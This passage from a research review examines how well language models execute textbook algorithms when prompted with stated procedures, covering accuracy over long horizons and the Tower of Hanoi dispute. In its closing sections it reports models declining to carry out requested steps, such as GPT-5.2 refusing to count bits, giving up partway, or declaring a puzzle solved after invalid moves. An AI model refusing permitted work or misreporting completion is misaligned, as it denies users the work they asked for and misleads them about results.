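*Supervised Chain of Thought* (Zhang and Ding, 2024) gives the most direct comparison between a plain request to think step by step and a prompt that states the steps. Zhang and Ding argue that the network holds many facts about a problem at any moment, but a written step can carry only some of them forward. The plain request leaves the model to select which ones.

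They gave GPT-4o, without tools, ten small tasks with 50 problems each. One prompt said only to think step by step. Another also said what to write after each step. A third asked for less useful steps, to imitate a model choosing its steps poorly. For example, one task was to decide whether a target word appeared an even or odd number of times. The useful instruction was to write "even" or "odd" after each word, and the less useful one was to write whether each word was the target. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on six of the tasks.

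| Task | Think step by step | Useful steps stated | Less useful steps stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd count | 94 | 100 | 42 |
| Position after moves around a ring | 78 | 100 | 26 |
| Contents of a stack after several operations | 92 | 96 | 0 |
| Addition | 84 | 88 | 0 |
| Sorting | 36 | 90 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 44 | 0 |

Over all ten tasks, GPT-4o averaged 74% with a plain request for steps, 90% when the prompt stated useful steps, and 20% when it forbade working. Sorting and multiplication account for half of the 16-point gain from stating the steps. On most of the other tasks, the gain was only a few problems out of 50, because GPT-4o already did well with the plain request. When the prompt forbade working, GPT-4o solved none of the problems on most tasks, so asking for steps made a larger difference than specifying them.

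Zhang and Ding also counted how often GPT-4o chose suitable steps by itself. On the four hardest tasks, which include addition, sorting and multiplication, it did so 84% of the time. Its scores with the plain request were lower than this rate would predict. If suitable steps always gave the same accuracy as stated steps, and unsuitable steps always failed, those scores would correspond to choosing well only 64% of the time. Poor choices therefore can't fully explain the low scores. Stating the steps probably also made GPT-4o carry them out more completely.

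*Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which extends this work, describes the less useful instructions as technically correct and usable by a person. They still led to far worse results than giving no instructions about the steps. Zhang and Ding advise users who are unsure of the right steps to let the model choose them.

### Algorithmic prompting

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, introduced the term "algorithmic prompting" for very detailed worked examples. They start from the observation that an ordinary worked example can fit several rules. In 182 + 376, the digits 2 and 6 give no carry, 8 and 7 give a carry of 1, and the last column gives none. A person knows that a carry occurs when a column adds up to more than 9. But the example also fits a rule that a carry occurs when one digit is even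 and the other odd, or that only the second column ever carries. (The wrong rules that Zhou and colleagues print do not fit their own sum, but the point stands.)

They remove the ambiguity by writing out the calculation behind each carry in the prompt and explaining the rule in words. They also copy the remaining digits into every step, so the model can always take the last digit instead of having to find, say, the seventh from the right. Leaving out either the carry calculation or the copying lowered accuracy.

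"Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning" tested OpenAI's Codex on sums whose answers had up to 19 digits. The prompt gave three worked examples that spelled out the procedure for addition, with answers of at most five digits. At 19 digits, Codex was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% when the examples gave only questions and answers. On multiplication with seven-digit answers, Codex scored 79.7% when the examples spelled out the procedure and 5.5% when they contained reasoning the model had generated after "let's think step by step". The multiplication result is the better evidence for this view, because both prompts included working and only one spelled out the procedure.

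When the prompt gave Codex the rules of addition but no worked example, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. The short scratchpad format that Nye and colleagues had used for training also did extremely badly as a prompt, but it did considerably better with details about how to obtain each digit and carry.

Zhou and colleagues then put errors into the worked examples to check whether Codex was following them. Accuracy dropped only slightly when a few steps contained errors, but fell almost to zero when every calculation step did. Codex was evidently using the arithmetic in the examples, not just copying their layout. When it answered the original addition prompt correctly, every intermediate step was also correct.

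A detailed procedure takes up space in the prompt and can interfere with other work. The addition tests stopped at 19 digits because longer sums began to exceed the 8,000 tokens Codex could handle. Inserting the addition procedure into examples of school word problems made Codex worse at working out what to add. Sending the sums to a second copy of the model, with its own prompt, doubled accuracy on word problems with large numbers, although some interference remained.

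### Thirty algorithms in ordinary language

In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to textbook algorithms, but used rules instead of full worked examples. They wrote prompts for thirty algorithms, including both string matchers, breadth-first search and Jarvis's march, and tested each on ten random problems.

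Each prompt describes the algorithm in numbered steps, with instructions such as "go to Step 1" for loops. It lists the values to print and includes the first line of the computation, so that the model starts executing the steps instead of rephrasing them. It also includes the instructions "Do not jump steps. Do not stop before completion." Zheng and colleagues banned "...", "Repeat" and "Continue" to prevent shortcuts in long, repetitive working.

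Other details make each step easier. The prompts list each item of a fixed list separately with its position, because finding an item by its position is itself a small computation. They put reasons before verdicts, so the model writes two brackets before it says whether they match. For some numerical comparisons, the model subtracts one value from the other, then checks the sign.

On the 26 algorithms without heavy arithmetic, GPT-4 solved all 260 problems. When Python code replaced the numbered steps, its average fell to about 65%. Two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003, averaged about 35% with the steps and about 25% with the code. These are GPT-4's scores on some of the algorithms:

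| Algorithm | Steps in ordinary language | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Naive string matching | 100 | 100 |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 100 | 80 |
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 80 |
| Depth-first search | 100 | 60 |
| Topological sorting | 100 | 20 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 100 | 0 |
| Jarvis's march | 0 | not reported |

Both prompts state the algorithm in full, so the 35-point difference comes from how they state it. The experiment did not test a plain instruction to find the pattern or search the graph and show the steps. GPT-4 had learned these algorithms in training and might have done well with that instruction too.

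The problems were also small. Lists had nine or ten items when one pass was enough, and five or fewer when the working would be long. For any one algorithm, ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%, but 260 out of 260 overall is strong evidence that GPT-4 could follow such rules reliably at this size.

When given the numbered steps for Knuth-Morris-Pratt, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older model, built the table for the pattern correctly in eight of ten problems but gave the right final answer in only three. Most of its failures must therefore have come after the table, during the scan of the text.

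All three models scored zero on both convex hull algorithms, Jarvis's march and Graham's scan. GPT-4 followed the steps and produced answers in the right format but got the arithmetic wrong. Stating a procedure cannot help much if the model cannot carry out one of its operations. For a convex hull, the prompt might at least need to break the cross-product test into single multiplications and subtractions, although nobody seems to have tested whether that would be enough.

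### Simulating code line by line

If the procedure is already available as a program, the prompt can tell the model to act as the computer. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, call this Chain of Simulation. The model goes through the code one line at a time and writes out the values of the variables as they change. One of their sample programs starts with a0 = −1, a1 = 0 and a2 = −6:

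| Line of code | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 += a2 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 = a2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 -= a0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| a1 = a0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| a0 -= a2 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

On programs of this kind, Chain of Simulation made GPT-4 more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did, but the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 70B stayed the same or fell slightly. Under the ordinary prompt, most of GPT-4's errors came in replies that gave the final result without a trace, a pattern that La Malfa and colleagues observed in more than 95% of cases. Telling GPT-4 to write every line addressed this problem directly, which would explain the improvement. Llama may have had this problem less often.

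On long lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo stopped simulating the sorting algorithm and wrote out the sorted list directly, and it was often right even with 40 numbers. With less common sorting algorithms, it traced the steps and failed on short lists. A model can sometimes do better by skipping the stated procedure if it has already learned a shortcut to the answer.

### The objection from Blocksworld

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, doubt that examples teach a model a general procedure at all. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to build given stacks. Their worked examples involved only a few blocks, while the test problems had up to 20, and the examples ranged from general to very specific:

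- One prompt gave the situation before and after each action and explained why the action was allowed. This format suits any planning problem, but it does not say how to choose the next action.
- Another demonstrated a method that solves every Blocksworld problem, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the stacks.
- A narrower one covered only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.

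They tested all the prompts on 261 problems of this narrow kind. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Situation and reason for each action | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| General Blocksworld method | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Method for a single stack | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

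Stechly and colleagues conclude that examples help only when they closely resemble the problem, and that the models were matching patterns rather than learning an algorithm. Their evidence is that accuracy fell drastically as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt, whereas a general method should work for 20 blocks as well as for three.

The table supports their argument less strongly. They write that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement, but GPT-4 scored 51.3% with the general method, not far below its 59.3% with the specific one, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method. The general method added between 16 and 46 points over the plain request, while the prompt that recorded every situation without a rule for choosing actions added almost nothing. These results support stating the procedure for a given kind of problem, but they also suggest that doing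 so won't be enough for a model to solve much larger problems.

Results from GPT-4-Turbo on simpler tasks are harder to reconcile with the procedural view. When asked to join the last letters of up to 20 words, the model scored 10.0% when prompted directly, 52.5% with "let's think step by step" and 51.1% with worked examples. It still scored 48.2% when the examples contained errors. GPT-4-Turbo perhaps avoided the collapse Zhou and colleagues saw with Codex because it had already learned how to do the task and needed only a prompt to write out the steps.

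On simplifying arithmetic expressions, worked examples scored 50.4% and the plain request 56.1%. Telling the model that every intermediate result was a single digit raised the score for the examples to 69.3% and lowered the score for the request to 42.8%. With 1,160 problems, these differences are too large to be chance.

Stechly and colleagues also argue that an accumulation of small errors cannot explain the failures on long expressions, because every model they checked solved all 118 possible single-digit calculations. But in a long expression, the model must also find the right brackets and copy everything else without error, which the check on isolated calculations didn't test. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models in Blocksworld lose track of where the blocks are as they carry out a plan, even when the prompt contains worked reasoning.

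Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence against the broader objection, since their prompt used five-digit examples and enabled Codex to do 19-digit sums. The prompt was much more explicit than a usual worked example, and it kept each step equally simple however long the sum. Stechly and colleagues are right that writing such prompts takes work, but that matters less for a classical algorithm because the textbook already contains a general procedure. The user mainly has to decide what each state line should record.

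### Tests on newer models

Recent studies offer much less support for worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for strong recent models, prompts with solved examples usually did no better than prompts without them, even when the researchers varied the number and selection of examples. The examples mainly helped the model produce the expected answer format. However, they showed general reasoning rather than stating a full algorithm.

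The closest evidence on the effect of stating the algorithm itself comes from Tomlinson and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2. On two of the three problems, the model already did so well with a plain request that stating a method could have improved its results only a little.

Small models may need more than a format for the state line. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) tested two models on six graph algorithms. The prompt supplied the current state of the graph and specified how to write the next action, but included no examples. Neither model completed any run correctly in 1,800 attempts. They also failed all of another 1,800 attempts in which the prompt asked for a short rationale before each action.

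Stating the complete procedure doesn't ensure that even a larger model will carry it out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures with every operation stated in the prompt. Each line combined two earlier results, as in "S₅ = S₄ / S₂". Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. It fell by more than 55 percentage points even for Kimi K2.5, the largest model tested, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

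Some of this decline comes from the arithmetic, because repeated multiplication and division can produce enormous or unstable numbers. But accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when the values stayed below 100. The models also did not always write out the steps they had been given. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer near the start of its output, without first writing the steps the prompt asked for. Apple's researchers had found a similar limit in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where models could fail even with the solution procedure in the prompt.

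Panda and colleagues could not have included a plain request as a comparison, because an arbitrary list of operations has no answer until someone states the operations. With breadth-first search, a model can recall the procedure from its training. No published study seems to have tested whether stating the full procedure still has an advantage over a plain request on textbook algorithms with the strongest models of 2026. The advantage has probably shrunk for familiar algorithms, since GPT-4o already chose suitable steps most of the time and newer models are likely to choose better. A stated procedure should still help when the user wants an unusual variant or a particular rule for ties, because nothing else specifies which one the user means.

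## Whether models carry a long procedure to its end

The second half of the usual instruction tells the model to run the procedure until it is complete. To do that correctly, the model has to get every step right, which is unlikely in a long procedure even when the error rate per step is low.

### Step accuracy and horizon length

*Step accuracy* is the share of single steps that a model carries out correctly. Suppose that it has a constant value p, that errors occur independently of each other, and that the model never corrects one. The chance of an error-free run of t steps is then pᵗ, the same calculation as in the earlier estimate for Jarvis's march. *Horizon length* is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half. Setting pᵗ to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

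t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

The last column of the table applies the same model to a breadth-first search of a graph with 50 nodes and 100 edges, which takes 50 removals from the queue and 200 neighbour checks.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length | Chance of an error-free run of 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | practically none |
| 99% | 69 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 78% |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | 98% |

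*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and stresses how steeply the horizon rises near perfect accuracy. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though the improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps.

Step accuracy depends on what counts as a step. The 50-node search could also count as 50 larger steps, each of which removes a node and checks all its neighbours. If the model gets 99% of the small steps right, it gets about 95% of the larger ones right, and the chance of finishing without an error is still 8%. Step accuracies therefore can't be compared between studies that divide the work differently.

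The formula's assumptions often fail. If accuracy falls during the run, the horizon will be shorter than predicted. If errors cluster in a few hard problems, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts. A model may also correct an error, or make one that does not affect the answer, as could happen in the last row of the five-node search.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total, so the conversation records every intermediate total.

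The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, but the model was more accurate than that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen as the run went on.

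To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so the length of the text alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to follow errors with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong.

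With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models did equally well at turn 100 whether or not the history contained errors. The software removes hidden working from earlier turns, and in the working that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Either reinforcement learning or this fresh start on each turn could explain the improvement.

They also measured the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model, managed more than 100. The limit was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 2,176 for GPT-5.

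These figures are for 80% accuracy. Under the simple formula, the usual horizon would be about three times as long, or roughly 6,800 steps for GPT-5, which corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.99%. But numbers can be added in any order, and Sinha and colleagues note that the single-turn task is in theory parallelizable. Errors that the model corrects along the way also don't count against it, because only the total is scored. GPT-5 might therefore manage far fewer steps of a graph search, where each removal from the queue depends on earlier ones.

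### Which parts of the record fail

A single figure for step accuracy can hide large differences between the parts of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and gave it a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to label the record a duplicate.

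Over 20 runs and 8,000 steps, the model made no errors in the count. But the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The model recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps back as well in the second half as in the first. The extra errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly marked as duplicates.

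Breadth-first search requires a similar judgement, because the model has to decide whether it has already seen each neighbour. If it writes down only the changes to the queue and the parent list, it will sometimes need to look a long way back, which Qwen3-8B did badly. Copying out the whole parent list at every step avoids this but takes much more text.

Adding information to the prompt did not reliably help in Serval's experiment. Placing a list of the codes seen so far before each record roughly halved the error rate on duplicates, but the count then went wrong in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text also disrupted the count in every run.

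Serval then added ten to the count once, at around step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. Writing down the state therefore preserves errors as well as correct values, unless something outside the model checks the state.

Falling scores on longer tasks do not show by themselves that the steps became less accurate. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends first calculating what a model's performance on short pieces would predict for the whole task, then measuring how far the real run departs from it. The stated arithmetic procedures that Panda and colleagues tested show why this matters. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in five-step procedures to 28% in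 95-step ones. This looks like a collapse, but a constant step accuracy of about 96% would produce both figures. (Averaging over ten models could still hide a decline in some of them.)

Using the wrong earlier value, swapping two values or skipping a step accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. Models almost never gave a correct answer after first giving a wrong one.

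### Six graph algorithms, step by step

*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* measured both single steps and complete runs. It tested two small models as released, as well as a separate version of each trained for every algorithm. The test graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, and a run took about 25 steps for every algorithm. At each step, the model received the current state and wrote one action, which a program applied to produce the next state.

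To measure step accuracy, the program gave the model the correct state at every step. In complete runs, the model worked from the state its own earlier actions had produced, and a run counted as correct if its final result matched the reference. This is slightly more lenient than *whole-run accuracy*, the share of problems in which every step is correct. The table compares these results with the prediction pᵗ, where p is the step accuracy and t is the average number of steps. All figures are percentages.

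| Algorithm | Llama 1B: steps | Runs predicted | Runs correct | Qwen 1.5B: steps | Runs predicted | Runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97 | 97 | 97.0 | 46 | 95 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96 | 96 | 97.0 | 46 | 94 |
| Graph colouring | 98.8 | 73 | 80 | 99.2 | 82 | 86 |
| Borůvka (spanning tree) | 92.7 | 16 | 21 | 92.9 | 17 | 25 |
| Prim (spanning tree) | 93.9 | 21 | 41 | 87.7 | 4 | 15 |
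| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 83.5 | 1 | 13 | 86.7 | 3 | 17 |

On Dijkstra's algorithm, the models got about 85% of steps right but only 13% to 17% of whole runs. The simple formula predicts even fewer correct runs. It matches Llama's results on the two searches almost exactly, but its predictions are too low nearly everywhere else.

Qwen's breadth-first searches show the main reason. The model made about 115 wrong steps over the 150 test graphs, yet only seven runs failed. Most of the errors must have clustered in a few graphs, leaving the others error-free. The number of failed runs in this experiment can therefore be explained without assuming that one error makes further errors more likely.

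Length doesn't explain why results differ between the algorithms, because all of them took about 25 steps. The model must compare edge lengths or distances in Dijkstra's, Prim's and Borůvka's methods, but not in the two searches. In failed runs of Dijkstra's algorithm, the first error came at around the fourth step.

The 1,800 failed runs mentioned earlier, in which the untrained models had to give a rationale before each action, may be weak evidence about the value of reasoning. The evaluation normally allowed 64 tokens per step and read only the first line as the action. If the same settings applied to the prompts that asked for a rationale, the program would have read the rationale as the action whenever a model followed the instruction.

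### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to reasoning models and to similar models without hidden reasoning. They asked for the complete list of moves and checked it with a program. On the easiest puzzles, the models without hidden reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began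 to collapse at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, they also started to write less hidden working, although most were well below their output limit.

When Shojaee and colleagues added a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models had difficulty executing logical steps as well as finding a strategy.

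*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test measured how much the models could or would write. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for twelve disks but not thirteen. Models also sometimes stopped early with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

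The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models as failing these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism and repeated the experiment using only solvable cases.

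In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than twelve disks. They argued that their main finding still holds, because models fail on three pairs, which need only 11 moves, and on eight disks, where the solution fits easily within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Running out of space can't explain an error that early. Skipping moves in the middle of the list could, but a wrong step is the simpler explanation for most of these failures.

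The simple formula also predicts a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of an error-free run. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at one size would succeed 64% of the time with one more disk, then 41%, 17% and 3% as further disks are added. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, so the formula predicts about 3% at nine disks, where its accuracy collapsed. The curve can therefore have this shape without a new limit on reasoning at a critical size.

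But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on was nearly perfect at five disks. If its success rate there was 95%, the formula predicts about 66% at eight disks, but the model's accuracy had collapsed by then. Its moves must have become less reliable on larger puzzles. River Crossing is even harder for its length. The first error comes as early as the fourth move, perhaps because each crossing requires checking who would be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models also saw fewer examples of it in training.

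The test with the algorithm supplied is weaker than it first appears, because the required answer was only a list of moves. The model did not have to write the positions of the disks after each move, though recording the state in this way helps on other tasks. Shojaee and colleagues found the same lack of improvement on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides. But the procedure they supplied for it tries moves and backtracks when they fail. The model still had to search for the solution, so that result does not show that it failed at just following instructions.

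Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures as errors of execution, since the models initially follow a correct plan for many moves. I think this fits the evidence better than an inability to find the method. But the distinction matters little to someone who wants a breadth-first search run to its end, because the prompt asks the model to execute the steps. The models in the dispute date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5's 2,176 additions suggest that the length at which runs fail has since increased.

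### A million moves in separate calls

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without hidden reasoning, and called it separately for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program passed both to the next call.

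The program also asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that a lead of k votes selects the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of an error-free run is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing a million moves without voting is effectively zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Voting helps this much because two or three independent answers are rarely all wrong.

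Voting would be much less effective if the same steps tended to go wrong every time. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Filtering also reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

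In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. The length of the whole run apparently does little harm when every call starts with a short, correct description of the position. But in this system the model made only one move per call, and a program carried the procedure to its end by keeping the record, running the loop and counting the votes, which a prompt telling a model to keep going does not do.

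### Four ways of not finishing

A run can fail because the model makes a wrong step, runs out of space, summarizes the remaining steps instead of carrying them out, or refuses. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) classify errors more specifically in *AlgBench*, a benchmark of over 3,000 new problems on 27 algorithms. Each problem comes with an instruction to use a named algorithm and not to run code. They sort errors into four groups: choosing or designing the wrong algorithm, executing it wrongly, departing from the requested method, and lacking the necessary knowledge. Other language models assigned these labels, so the error counts are less certain than the accuracy scores.

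All nine leading models did much worse on shortest paths between all pairs of nodes than on shortest paths from a single node. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, scored 38% on all pairs and 78% on a single node. The usual all-pairs method, Floyd-Warshall, tries every node as a possible stop between every pair, which takes 1,000 checks for ten nodes. The longer procedure probably explains part of the gap, although the two scores come from different problems.

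AlgBench's execution errors include arithmetic slips, mixed-up indices, missed neighbours and *incorrect termination*, where the model stops on the wrong condition. For example, it may end a search as soon as the target enters the queue, although the algorithm requires the target to reach the front. The output may still look complete after a wrong step. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by Qwen3-4B at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, where it wrote that all the disks had reached the final peg.

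**Running out of length.** A complete record can be very long. For a graph of 500 nodes, one parent list takes about 1,000 tokens if each entry and its comma take two. Copying the list after each of 500 removals would take half a million tokens, nearly eight times the limit in the Tower of Hanoi tests. A model can also waste tokens. Sun and colleagues describe an error they call *strategic over-exploration*, in which the model sets up a correct dynamic programming table but looks for a better method instead of filling it in. In one example, the model wrote out the rule for the table and the starting values, then continued with "Wait, maybe there is a better solution". In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), some long runs on mathematics problems ended in a loop of repeated text.

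A model **summarises** when it writes some of the steps and replaces the rest with a remark that they continue in the same way, or simply gives a result, as GPT-4 did with the comparisons in its Quick Sort. All 15 models tested by Panda and colleagues wrote too few steps more often when the procedure required 95 steps than when it required five. For Qwen3-4B, the share of such replies rose by 54 percentage points. Only 37% of the replies with the right number of steps had every step correct, so counting steps is not enough to detect errors. AlgBench has no separate class for summarising. The closest is *direct mathematical calculation*, in which the model skips the requested procedure and derives the answer from a formula.

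Models sometimes explicitly decline to carry out the detailed steps of a procedure, such as computing a table of running totals. Sun and colleagues call this *execution unwillingness*, and GPT-5.2's refusals to count bits are an example. A model can also refuse partway through a run. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* found that models working in one long run often wrote that they were giving up.

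An instruction to run until complete is meant to prevent summarising and refusal, and banning phrases such as "repeat" makes it more specific. The instruction cannot raise the output limit, and a longer written run gives the model more chances to make a mistake. None of these experiments tested the same prompt with and without the instruction to finish. Such a test would need to count all four outcomes separately, because a prompt that turns summaries into complete but incorrect runs would leave final-answer accuracy unchanged.

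## The view that asking is no longer necessary

In 2022, language models often answered a problem directly unless the prompt asked for steps. Most current models write steps without being asked, either in the reply or in hidden reasoning. On this view, asking for working therefore now uses extra time and tokens and adds little accuracy.

Models can show their working even when told not to. Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen4-Max for only the final answer to mathematics questions. A model acting as judge read 80 of its long replies and found a real reasoning step in every one.

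### Small gains on science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the request on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with no textbook algorithm problems. They asked eight models each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, "without any explanation or thinking", and another told it to think step by step.

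Asking for steps raised the average accuracy of the five models without built-in reasoning by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Their replies took 35% to 600% longer.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2 points.

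The average can rise while the all-correct score falls. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right and gets a hard one right 20% of the time. When it shows its working, it gets the easy one right 97% of the time and the hard one 80%. Its average rises from 60% to 88.5%. But the chance of 25 correct answers in a row on the easy question falls from 100% to 0.97²⁵, or 47%, and on the hard question it stays below 1%. The average is more useful to someone who asks once, while the all-correct score matters more for software that puts the same kind of problem to a model thousands of times.

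Two of the three reasoning models gained very little. o3-mini improved by 2.9 points on average and o4-mini by 3.1, or about six questions out of 198 each. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points, and its all-correct score fell by 13.1. Asking for steps added 20% to 80% to the response time, or 10 to 20 seconds. These models were probably reasoning under both prompts, so the comparison, like the one for GPT-5 in GTBench, measures what the request adds to hidden reasoning.

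In a third condition, the prompt gave no instruction about working and no answer format. Most replies contained brief reasoning before the answer. Meincke and colleagues conclude that many models reason by default and that demanding a direct answer can do harm by preventing that reasoning.

### Large gains on mathematics and symbolic tasks

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, which Sprague and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, looks at first like evidence for the opposite view. They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 separate comparisons. The average gains in *To CoT or not to CoT?* depend heavily on the type of task:

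| Type of task | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| All others together | 0.7 |

The symbolic category includes finding shortest paths in a graph, so classical algorithms belong to the group with the largest average gain. But it also includes sorting words, on which Codex lost about ten points in the BIG-Bench Hard tests, so the average does not reliably predict the gain on any single algorithm.

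Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains from asking for working reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Because the output counts too, this split depends partly on how the model answered, but the finding is consistent with the other results.

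They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem, then either answered at once or worked through the plan in writing. On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from writing out the execution, and little came from having a plan. This is relevant to breadth-first search or Jarvis's march, where the textbook already supplies the plan and only the execution is left.

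### Why both findings can be true

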